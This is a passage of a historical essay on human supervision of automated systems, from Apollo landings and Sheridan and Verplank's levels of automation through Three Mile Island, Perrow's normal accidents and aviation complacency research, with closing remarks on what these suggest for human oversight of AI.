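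Mindell also points out that the astronauts spent at least as much time monitoring and managing the computer as flying. They shared their decisions, he says, with controllers on the ground and, through the software, with the people who had written it. Errors came from both people and equipment. On Apollo 8, Jim Lovell accidentally erased part of the computer's memory by pressing a wrong button, which NASA had sworn would never happen. On Apollo 14, a faulty abort button might have ended the landing, so the crew reprogrammed the computer in flight to work around it.

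Yet on all six landings, the pilot overrode the automatic system and landed manually. Mindell's explanation is partly political, since manual landings let NASA and the public regard the flights as a human achievement. Choosing manual control all six times does look like a preference as well as a response to bad ground. The Space Shuttle's record supports his explanation, because its pilots also flew every landing by hand, although it had automatic landing equipment.

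But there was also a sound technical reason for wanting a pilot, because Armstrong could see boulders that the computer could not detect. NASA's uncrewed Surveyor craft had landed on the Moon automatically from 1966, so a landing did not strictly need a person. Two of the seven failed, though, and there is no fair comparison because no lander with a crew came down fully automatically.

Fred Martin, who managed software for the command module, argued from the training vehicles that humans could not fly the descent without an autopilot. These vehicles were wingless, jet-powered frames that imitated lunar gravity. Two of them crashed before Apollo 11, and Armstrong had to eject from one. The crashes are weak evidence for such a general claim, since they may show only that the trainer was dangerous. After returning from the Moon, Armstrong insisted that NASA keep using it because nothing else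 came as close to the real landing. The safest conclusion is that Armstrong chose where to land and the computer made it possible for him to steer there.

### Why direct steering fails at a distance

A pilot in the lander could respond at once to what he saw. An operator on Earth would have seen the result of each command about 2.6 seconds after sending it, because the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away and a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way. That delay was easily acceptable for a decision like Bales's "Go", but it was too long for steering the lander by hand.

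The crossover model from the work on human operators gives a rough estimate of how much the signal delay limits control. A signal delay of 2.6 seconds and a human delay of 0.3 seconds add up to 2.9 seconds. The phase margin, π/2 − ωτ, then reaches zero at 1.57 ÷ 2.9 = 0.54 radians per second, or one swing in about 12 seconds. Anyone who tries to follow a target more closely than this limit allows will make the machine swing further and further off. Without the signal delay, the same person's limit would be one swing every 1.2 seconds.

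At MIT in the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied how people cope with such delays by having operators work a mechanical hand through an artificial one. The operators made a movement, stopped, and waited to see where the hand had ended up before making the next one, rather than steering continuously. This "move and wait" strategy keeps the hand stable, because the operator makes no corrections while his information is out of date. A task takes roughly as long as it would without a delay, plus one full delay for every pause. If picking up a rock takes 10 seconds without a delay and requires ten separate movements, the delay to the Moon adds at least 26 seconds.

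The obvious remedy for the delay was to make each instruction cover more of the task. In a 1967 article, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed putting a computer beside the mechanical hand. The operator would tell it to grasp the rock, and the computer would use its own sensors to guide the fingers without waiting for signals from Earth. The operator would wait once, instead of ten times, before checking the result and giving the next instruction.

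They called this arrangement supervisory control. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes Sheridan's later definition, in which one or more people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer "itself closes an autonomous control loop". The person therefore works outside the fast loop, whereas Birmingham and Taylor's gunner was a component of it. As well as watching for the loop to fail, the supervisor sets its goals, checks the results and changes the instructions.

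Apollo's crews already did much of this. They selected a program, watched its results on the display and stepped in when they had to. They supervised because the work was too fast and too complicated to do by hand, and the same reason applies to many machines on Earth. Distance was not a reason, since the crews sat beside the computer.

### Ten ways to share a decision

Supervisory control leaves open how much the computer may do before it consults anyone. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten possibilities in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report for the US Navy's research office on remotely operated underwater vehicles. In shortened form, they are:

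| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out what the person has already worked out | The whole job up to that point |
| 2 | Helps to find the options | Choosing one |
| 3 | Finds the options and suggests one | Following the suggestion or not |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and does it if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
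| 6 | Selects an action, announces it, and does it unless the person objects in time | Stopping it |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports if the person asks | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports if it determines that the person should know | Receiving any report |
| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | Nothing |

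Levels five and six differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. For example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline might communicate with a ship by sound. If its sensors suggest a leak, its computer might choose to close a valve. At level five, the computer proposes this to the operator and leaves the valve open until he approves. At level six, it announces that it will close the valve in 30 seconds and does so unless he objects.

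Distance causes a delay here too. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so if the vehicle is 3 kilometres away, the announcement takes 2 seconds to reach the ship and an objection takes 2 seconds to return. The operator therefore has 26 seconds to notice the message, understand it and object.

Suppose the computer makes 1,000 such proposals, of which 20 are wrong. The operator correctly judges every proposal he reads, but he misses 50 at random. On average, 49 of those 50 will be good and one will be bad. At level five, the vehicle carries out none of the 50, so it loses 49 good actions and avoids one bad one. At level six, it carries out all 50. The results for the other 950 are the same at both levels.

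Level five, which requires approval, is therefore the better choice only if a wrong action does more than 49 times as much harm as a failure to act. That may well be true if closing the valve could burst the pipe, but it is probably false if the pipe is leaking oil and someone can easily reopen the valve.

In today's terms, level five has a human in the loop and level six has a human on the loop. The newsletter article *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* matches them the same way. The match is fair in hindsight, although nobody in 1978 seems to have used "on the loop" in this sense.

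The scale cannot assign a single level to the Apollo 11 landing. In the final minutes the computer adjusted the throttle without anyone's approval, which is about level seven, while Armstrong chose the landing site himself, which is level one. Slava Gerovitch, in his chapter on the Soviet programme for Dick and Launius, objects more generally to placing such systems on a line between manual and automatic. He writes that some Soviet missions failed because cosmonauts lacked the authority to use controls they had, or did not receive crucial information in time. The level numbers do not capture either problem. For example, an operator at level five may have the right to refuse but lack the information to know that he should.

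### NASA's part in the origin

A popular article on the blog of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, comes close to saying that the human in the loop came from NASA. It recounts how the Mercury astronauts disliked a role that a chimpanzee could fill and sought more control, and it concludes that a "battle for decision-making authority" between people and automated aids had begun. The article describes the start of that contest but does not trace the origin of the phrase. Its date for the contest is also too late, since Fitts's group was dividing work between people and machines in 1951.

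Mindell's account does not support a NASA origin for the human in the loop, although he argues that the relation between people and machines is central to the history of spaceflight. He traces that relation back through instrument flying and wartime gunnery, and describes the Apollo landings as "in some sense the culmination" of the century's work on feedback and computing.

NASA did not invent the phrase, which was in print at the Naval Research Laboratory in 1958, the year NASA opened. Anderson and Fort place all its early uses in control engineering, mostly for weapons. NASA and its contractors adopted the engineers' meaning. One volume of *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, a series on design methods, is titled "Man in the Loop" (Smith, 1967). A NASA report on Apollo crew procedures uses "man-in-the-loop" only to describe simulators in which a live person took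 part.

NASA has a better claim to part of the engineering idea. On Mercury, engineers gained practical experience of a person who could both monitor an automatic system and replace it, and on Apollo a crew supervised a digital computer. Ferrell and Sheridan also took their problem from the prospect of work on the Moon. But the idea of the person as a component had come from gunnery, an early analysis of the person as a monitor had come from air traffic control, and the ten-level scale came out of naval research.

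NASA probably had its greatest influence on the public image of the capable guardian, who stays calm and rescues the situation when the machine fails. The Air Force promoted this image too. According to Mindell, its publicity for the X-20, a planned orbital bomber, repeatedly stressed the man in the loop and praised "the cool hand of a skilled pilot". But the X-20 never flew. NASA's astronauts did, and half a billion people watched Armstrong and Aldrin walk on the Moon.

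It is harder to say how far that image shaped later ideas about AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* traces today's human in the loop to three lineages: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises important actions; and machine learning, where people's responses train the system. Spaceflight is not listed separately, though it could belong to the first. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that the phrase now implies safety in AI systems where that implication is unwarranted. An astronaut landing by hand could easily suggest safety, unlike Birmingham and Taylor's gunner. The phrase may plausibly have come to sound reassuring partly because of such images, but neither Mindell nor Anderson and Fort document the connection.

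## Three Mile Island and the redesign of the operator's job, 1979 to the 1980s

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this as the most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power history, though very little radiation escaped. The roughly 2 million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

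In the best-known cases from Mercury and Apollo, a person made up for a machine's failure or limitations. At Three Mile Island, a valve failed, the emergency cooling started automatically, as designed, and the operators reduced the flow of cooling water.

### How water cools the reactor

The reactor had two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit flowed through the hot core at nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure, which kept it liquid far above its usual boiling point. It then passed through steam generators, where its heat passed through the walls of metal tubes and boiled the water of the secondary circuit. The steam drove a turbine. If the water supply to the steam generators (the feedwater) stopped, they could not keep removing the core's heat.

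A tank called the pressurizer kept the primary circuit at the right pressure. It held water with a cushion of steam on top. If the pressure rose too high, a relief valve above the tank opened to let steam out. If that valve stuck open, operators could shut a second valve, the block valve, in the same pipe.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, because radioactive material in it goes on decaying. Just after a shutdown, this heat is about 6% of what the reactor produced when running, so the core has to stay under water. The control room had no gauge for the water level around the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer.

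### The first eight minutes

The plant was running at 97% of full power when, 36 seconds after 4 a.m., its feedwater pumps began to stop. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds. Pressure in the primary circuit rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction.

The pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the electric power that opened the valve had gone off. This meant that the valve had been commanded to close, not that it had closed, but the operators assumed that it had shut.

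Three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was closed on each of the two supply lines. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes.

Two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started two large emergency pumps, which pushed about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the primary circuit. The level in the pressurizer, already rising, continued to rise. About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

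Frederick was following his training. Instructors had taught the operators not to let the primary circuit "go solid", which means fill completely with water and lose its cushion of steam, because the pressure is then hard to control. He later testified that the fast-rising water level had made him think this was about to happen.

In fact the circuit was losing water. By five and a half minutes, the pressure was so low that the remaining water began to boil. Steam takes up much more room than water, so steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water out and up into the pressurizer. The level there rose still further, and the operators began to drain water from the circuit. At eight minutes Craig Faust, the other operator, opened the two closed feedwater valves. The delay in opening them added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

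The crew were working a control loop in which the measurement had started to move the wrong way. Normally, the level in the pressurizer falls when there is less water in the circuit. Once the water was boiling, less water in the reactor meant more steam there and a higher level in the pressurizer. Draining water was the right response to a rising level under normal conditions, but now it made the level rise again and left the reactor with even less water.

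The crew could have saved the core by doing nothing. The cooling circuit lost about 32,000 gallons of water in the first 100 minutes, including some that the operators drained themselves. That is an average of 320 gallons a minute, and the emergency pumps were delivering three times as much. The comparison is rough because a fuller circuit would have leaked faster, but the margin was wide.

### Two hours of misread signs

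More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust said afterwards, because it gave the crew no useful information. Over the next two hours they had plenty of evidence of a leak:

| What the crew could observe | How they took it | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe below the relief valve was very hot | Leftover heat, plus a small leak they already knew about | The valve was open |
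| Water was collecting on the floor of the reactor building | Water of unknown origin, which they should not pump outside | It had come through the valve |
| The neutron count in the core was higher than normal | They did not recognise its importance | Steam was displacing water in the core |
| The main coolant pumps were shaking | The pumps or pipes might break | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

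The hot pipe was the plainest clue that the relief valve was open. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required the crew to shut the block valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 198°F on ordinary days, so following the second procedure would have meant closing the block valve during normal operation. When the pipe reached about 230°F by Zewe's recollection, and 285°F according to the plant's records, the crew mistakenly attributed the heat to other causes.

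The operators switched off two of the shaking pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 to protect them, again as they had learned to do. Water no longer circulated through the core. By about 6 a.m. some of the fuel rods had burst. At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes into the accident, someone closed the block valve.

It isn't clear who deserves the credit for closing the block valve. On a conference call shortly after 6, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked whether it was shut. Frederick once testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew had simply run out of ideas. In two of these three accounts, someone new to the situation prompted the crew to close the valve.

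Closing the valve stopped the leak, but for nearly an hour nobody turned the emergency pumps back up. As much as two thirds of the core was above the water, and parts of it reached about 3,500 to 4,000°F (1,900 to 2,200°C).

### The same mistake at Davis-Besse

In September 1977 a relief valve had already stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. As at Three Mile Island, the pressure fell while the pressurizer level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and somebody closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The plant suffered no serious damage.

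Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated the event. More than a year before Three Mile Island, one of the company's engineers warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core. Neither the company nor the NRC passed the lesson on to the operators of other plants.

The crews at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island misread the same instrument in the same way, which is the best reason not to treat the accident at Three Mile Island as a lapse by four men on a night shift. A training instructor who knew about Davis-Besse could have explained in five minutes why the reading was misleading.

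### What the investigators found

Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six potential "human, design and mechanical failures" behind the damage. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report found that the operators' actions were the main reason a minor fault became a serious accident. It attributed those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

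The President's Commission found that people in the NRC and the industry knew that outdated control rooms could seriously handicap operators in an accident, yet the agency kept licensing new plants with similar ones. As early as 1975, the NRC had considered requiring extra instruments to help diagnose accidents. The industry's trade association objected, partly because the instruments would cover accidents more severe than plants had to be designed for, and the requirement was delayed.

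The regulator's own engineers came to much the same view. The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) identifies the main deficiency as "the inadequate attention that had been paid" to the human element at every level. It explains that the industry had tried for years to build a fail-safe machine. Designers relied little on operators in the first moments of an emergency and used automatic systems and interlocks to limit what operators had to do.

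Nobody had designed American reactors to depend on the operator as a rescuer, in the way Kraft said Mercury's success came to depend on the astronaut. It is therefore too simple to say that the accident turned the human in the loop from a rescuer into a hazard. The reactors' designers had largely left the operator out of the safety argument but kept him in the control room, with switches that could override the emergency cooling. He had authority like a Mercury astronaut's, but no direct view of what was happening inside the reactor.

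The task force still saw operators as the last line of reliance, because they must improvise if the safety systems fail and no procedure fits. It also described them as the first, because good operation prevents emergencies. But someone now had to design the operator's job. The task force hoped that regulators would begin to ask "how much credit to allow for operator action", as well as how to account for operator error.

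### The new job

The task force made its recommendations in 1979, and over the next few years the NRC and the industry put many of them into effect. The main reforms each answered something that had gone wrong:

| Reform | What had gone wrong | What changed for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room reviews | A light showed a command instead of a valve's position, and important alarms were lost among trivial ones | More direct measurements, with safety alarms set apart |
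| Safety status display | The evidence was scattered over many panels | A few vital readings in one place |
| Simulators and drills | The crew had never practised this combination of faults | Practice in diagnosis, including accidents worse than the plant's design allowed for |
| Symptom-based procedures | The crew had to identify the accident before they could choose the right instructions | Instructions that start from the readings |
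| Technical adviser on each shift | The crew needed help to diagnose a complex fault | A colleague trained to analyse the plant's behaviour |
| Time limits on credited actions | Safety cases could count on a fast human response | Equipment must act if people may not have time |

Symptom-based procedures changed the work most. Under the older procedures, an operator first decided what sort of accident he had and then followed the steps for it. The crew at Three Mile Island never realised that they were losing coolant, so their instructions for a loss of coolant did not help them. Under a symptom-based procedure, the operator first checks how far the water is below its boiling point at the present pressure, which anyone can work out from two gauges. Water at 290°C is about 50 degrees below boiling at the plant's normal pressure, but at half that pressure it is about to boil. If the margin is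 too small, the operator keeps pumping water in, whatever the cause.

Birmingham and Taylor wanted equipment to take over the gunner's calculations. Here the procedure and the display take over part of the operator's reasoning, for a similar reason. People diagnose badly when they are frightened, short of time and surrounded by alarms.

The adviser was there to help the crew understand what the plant was doing. The disputed story of the block valve gives some support for having one, since someone who had not spent two hours defending the first diagnosis may find it easier to question. But this is only one episode, and an adviser who sits with the crew from the start might come to share their mistake.

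The task force also wanted shift supervisors to have an engineering degree or its equivalent within five years. It proposed limits on long shifts and independent checks that maintenance workers had left valves in the right position.

### How soon a safety case may count on a person

The NRC's *Item B-17* records that the agency identified the issue behind the limits on credited action in 1978, a year before the accident. Some reactors needed an operator to rearrange the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe broke, and the time available depended on the size of the break. The NRC wanted a rule for deciding when an operator could be trusted to do this in time and when the equipment had to act automatically.

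The American National Standards Institute published one such rule in 1984, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*. It gives a method for calculating the minimum time that a safety analysis must allow for operators to respond. In a hypothetical case, a tank runs dry 15 minutes after a pipe breaks, but the analysis must allow the crew 20 minutes to notice, decide and act. The designer may not assume that the crew will switch to another tank in time, and must either make the switch automatic or fit a bigger tank.

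This is a more exact idea of human oversight than anything in the space programme. A person counts as a safeguard only for a particular action, and only with enough time to carry it out. Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe who may decide, but not whether that person has enough time to do so.

The rule protects the plant if operators do too little or act too late, but it does not stop them from interfering during the first 20 minutes, when the design assumes no help from them. Frederick did too much within five minutes. A rule about when operators may turn emergency cooling down was better protection against interference. Soon after the accident, the NRC told plants with this type of reactor to leave emergency cooling running until the water was safely below boiling point.

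### Did the reforms work?

The NRC says the changes after the accident reduced the risk to the public, but its summary gives no figures, and an agency is not the best judge of its own rules. The accident record is slightly better evidence. By a rough count, American commercial reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and they have run for more than 4,000 since without an accident as serious. If the risk had been the same throughout, the chance of the worst accident happening in the first 500 reactor-years would have been about one in nine. This suggests, but only weakly, that something improved.

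It also can't show which change was responsible. The NRC tightened its rules on pipes, valves, fire protection and automatic shutdown in the same years, and sent more inspectors to live near the plants. The industry founded its own institute to set standards and examine training. Nobody ran a comparison group of plants with new procedures and old control rooms.

There is also evidence that the discipline weakened. In a 1997 notice, the NRC warned that plants were changing the operator actions and response times that their safety cases relied on, often without enough thought about whether people could carry them out. The agency had taken enforcement action in some cases. The 1979 task force had warned that the accident's effects on people's attitudes would fade with time.

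### Perrow's argument that some accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow responded more radically in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that in certain systems serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, however well people design the operators' jobs. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is put together, not because they are frequent.

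Perrow looked for two properties in a system, complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack in which to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely brings down the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

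Three Mile Island fits the theory well. Workers that night had been clearing a blockage in equipment that purified water in the secondary circuit. A faulty valve there probably let water leak into the compressed-air lines that controlled other valves, and this caused the feedwater pumps to fail. Few people would have expected a blocked water purifier to threaten the reactor core.

Perrow also argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled place conflicting demands on their operators. Because no rulebook covers every combination of faults in a complex system, the people on the spot must be free to investigate and improvise, but tight coupling means they must also carry out rehearsed instructions at once. No way of organising the staff can fully meet both demands. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact.

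Researchers on high-reliability organisations, among them Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, thought this too gloomy. They studied groups such as aircraft carrier crews, who do dangerous and complicated work every day with few disasters. Authority on a carrier is normally strictly hierarchical, but in a crisis it moves to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. If they are right, an organisation can sometimes combine obedience with improvisation.

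*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that people in such organisations value maintenance, check one another's work and treat small irregularities as warnings. The crew at Three Mile Island had not treated the hot pipe as a warning. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) interprets the accident mainly as a case of staff becoming so used to minor faults and informal workarounds that the real warning seemed normal.

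I don't think either camp wins outright.

Davis-Besse counts against Perrow, because by 1979 someone had already seen the dangerous combination and written it down, and it was no longer unforeseeable. But the high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, which makes it hard to tell skill from luck. An aircraft carrier's crew also practises its dangerous task many times a day, whereas a reactor operator may never meet a serious accident in a career.

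The engineer Nancy Leveson takes a middle position between them, which Kroll and colleagues adopt. An added safeguard helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model, but it may do harm if they add it without one. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still. At Three Mile Island, another alarm would only have added to the 100 already sounding, while a sensor on the relief valve would have corrected the operators' false belief that the valve was closed.

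### Applying the disasters to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, with Stuart Geiger as its third author. AUC ("area under the curve") is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases. The title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book that blamed car makers for dangers they had attributed to drivers. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers make a similar mistake when they treat a model's test scores as proof of safety, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified.

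They discuss the human in the loop under the heading "Kick the Can". An organisation that has not worked out whether a tool suits a risky task may leave that decision to its staff. Their example is a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take. The nurse assigned to check the chatbot gets the blame for missing the error, even if she lacked the information to catch it. They draw on Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone and Lisanne Bainbridge's argument that people make poor backups for automation they do not actively control.

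The nurse's position resembles Frederick's, but Kroll and colleagues make little use of the resemblance. They cite Three Mile Island only briefly, as a case of fragmented knowledge about the state of maintenance. If they mean the closed feedwater valves, that failure hardly affected the outcome. The valve light and the pressurizer gauge would have been better examples, since both show how a trained person who is present and attentive can still be wrong.

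Kroll and colleagues draw a different lesson from car safety than the NRC's task force did. In 1979 the NRC engineers complained that car safety had concentrated on the vehicle and neglected the driver, and they wanted reactors to avoid that error. Kroll and colleagues use cars to warn against putting the burden on the user. The two positions are compatible, because both reject the idea that a safe design and a safe operator are separate things. But the advice to learn from past disasters is incomplete until someone finds out whether a particular industry has neglected the design or the operator.

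Barkett and colleagues draw a lesson for AI companies from the accident. They argue that important safety information existed at Three Mile Island but never reached the people who could act on it, and that a safety team's findings in an AI company may likewise fail to reach those who decide on a release. The Davis-Besse incident fits this argument better than the events in the Three Mile Island control room do. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their three cases, all disasters, show how such failures develop but not how often they happen.

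Kroll and colleagues leave open whether the methods of safety engineering will work for AI, since developers train a model on examples instead of specifying its behaviour step by step. The reforms of the 1980s suggest one practical difficulty. Engineers could give reactor operators a short list of readings, such as the margin below boiling, that showed whether the core was in danger even when nobody knew why. A nurse checking a chatbot's advice about a drug has no such readings and has to work out for herself whether the drug is safe.

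## Why people who supervise automation miss its failures, 1980 to the 2000s

The operators at Three Mile Island faced a fault they had never practised, with no gauge for the water around the core. Airline pilots had better instruments and much more practice, but in the same years aviation researchers found that they too could miss the failure of an automatic system right in front of them. NASA did or paid for much of this research, and a good part of it took place at the agency's Ames Research Center in California.

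### Crew training after Tenerife

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, killing 583 people. The captain of the KLM aircraft had begun his take-off without permission while the other aircraft, operated by Pan American, was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the Pan American aircraft had left the runway. The captain said it had, and nobody raised the question again.

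The collision drew attention to how crews work together, although automation played no part in it. At a NASA workshop in 1979, researchers and airlines discussed accidents in which someone in the cockpit had information that could have saved the aircraft, but the crew didn't use it. Airlines then developed the training now called crew resource management. Captains learn to invite challenges, junior crew members learn to state worries plainly, and crews learn to divide the work so that someone is always flying the aircraft. United Airlines introduced a full programme in 1981.

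An earlier crash shows why such training could solve only part of the problem. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes an Eastern Airlines flight that approached Miami on a clear night in December 1972. A landing-gear light failed to come on, so the crew flew level at 2,000 feet on autopilot while they investigated. The captain and first officer took out the bulb and had trouble putting it back. Meanwhile, the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descending spiral. Nobody noticed, although the instruments were working, a chime sounded, and a radar operator in Miami radioed an ambiguous question. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing about 100 people.

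Under crew resource management, one of the pilots would have had the job of watching the altitude. But the pilots also believed the autopilot was holding it, so they had a reason to think nobody needed to watch.

### Wiener and Curry's doubts about the cockpit

Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of Ames, thought that engineers could now automate almost any cockpit task. They asked which ones engineers *should* automate, and suspected that cockpits might already be too automated. They treated the "man in the loop" as a trade-off, asking when a person should be part of the control loop and what the flight loses by including or excluding him.

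Some tasks were easy to assign to either the pilot or a machine. An airliner can develop a swinging motion too fast for a pilot to damp, so a machine damps it. The captain would still choose another airport in bad weather. Designers disagreed about landing in poor visibility. Some wanted to project flight information in front of the pilot's eyes so that he could keep flying, while others thought a pilot could only add errors to an automatic landing.

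Wiener and Curry also distinguished automating control from automating monitoring. An autopilot controls the aircraft while the pilot monitors it. With a ground proximity warning system, the pilot flies and the machine sounds an alarm if the aircraft gets too close to the ground. After Congress required the warning system in 1974, crashes into terrain fell sharply, even though pilots complained of false alarms. Fitts's group had already recommended in 1951 that machines should monitor people.

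Adding alarms did not always help. A Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and alerts, and the later 747 had 455. In 1976 a false stall warning at Denver led a crew to abandon a take-off at about 150 knots, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. In 1978 a captain ignored three correct warnings and landed 61 knots too fast.

In March 1979, a twin-engined Nord 262 crashed in the Pacific near Los Angeles after a safety device triggered the error it was meant to prevent. The device was designed to detect a loss of engine power and turn that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air, which reduced drag and was supposed to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, so the device disabled the right engine, which was working normally. The crew then shut down the left engine by mistake.

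Cases like these show what can go wrong, but not how often. There was even less evidence that pilots were losing skill. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost skill, and relied on people who trained pilots. One was a manager who had doubled part of the training for first officers moving from a highly automated aircraft to an older one. He thought the automation led to "inactivity or complacency". Many pilots apparently held a similar view, since they regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice.

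### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge turned such worries into a general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. She begins with a designer who considers people unreliable and therefore automates as much as he can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

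Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without practice, which is now called deskilling. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore perform like a beginner. Even a small loss of skill could matter, as an example from the crossover model shows. If an operator follows a target at 4 radians per second and his delay grows from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, his phase margin falls from about 21 degrees to just below zero, and his corrections make the swings grow.

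The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. According to Bainbridge, operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator taking over from a failed machine may have only seconds. The failure probably means that something unusual is happening, so he needs more skill than usual, but he is likely to have less.

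Bainbridge concludes from Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Asking the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the designer installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, then a person who has to check its decisions as it makes them has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

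Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. If a fault occurs once in 5,000 flights, a pilot who makes 500 flights a year will meet it about once in ten years. Written procedures can only partly replace practice, since they cannot cover everything. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

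Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping costs little, the system should shut itself down. Designers should also make failures obvious, because an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until the fault is beyond control. Some operators already took manual control on their own initiative. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

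Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper, and one step in her argument is too strong, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. A pilot cannot repeat an autopilot's calculations, for example, but he can see that the aircraft is descending when it should be level. Bainbridge partly allows for this when she writes that a person can still judge whether a computer's decisions are acceptable. Her argument is most convincing where the only way to check an answer is to work it out again.

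### Complacency needs a second task

*Automation complacency* means checking a system less when it has usually worked. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh were the first to measure its effect on performance. Forty people worked on a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel, while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch.

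The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. In this experiment, changes in reliability kept people alert. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what the routine missed. Wiener and Curry had guessed instead that moderately reliable equipment would be the most insidious, because it works well enough to seem highly reliable.

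When participants had only the system to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This doesn't fit the idea that operators miss failures because they are bored. The participants who missed failures were busy with other tasks, like the Eastern crew with their light bulb, and they probably gave their attention to the tasks that could not wait.

Boredom could still be a cause, because a 30-minute session barely reaches the limit that Bainbridge took from Mackworth. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, see a close link between poor monitoring and thinking about unrelated matters. The experiment also had to include far more failures than a pilot meets at work, so it may understate the problem in real cockpits if frequent failures keep people alert.

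### Seeing the facts without understanding them

*Situation awareness* means knowing what a system is doing, what it means and what will probably happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley did much to define it, and in 1995 she and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it. Their participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem. Some worked without it, some received its advice or approved its choices, and some left the decisions to it. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide for themselves.

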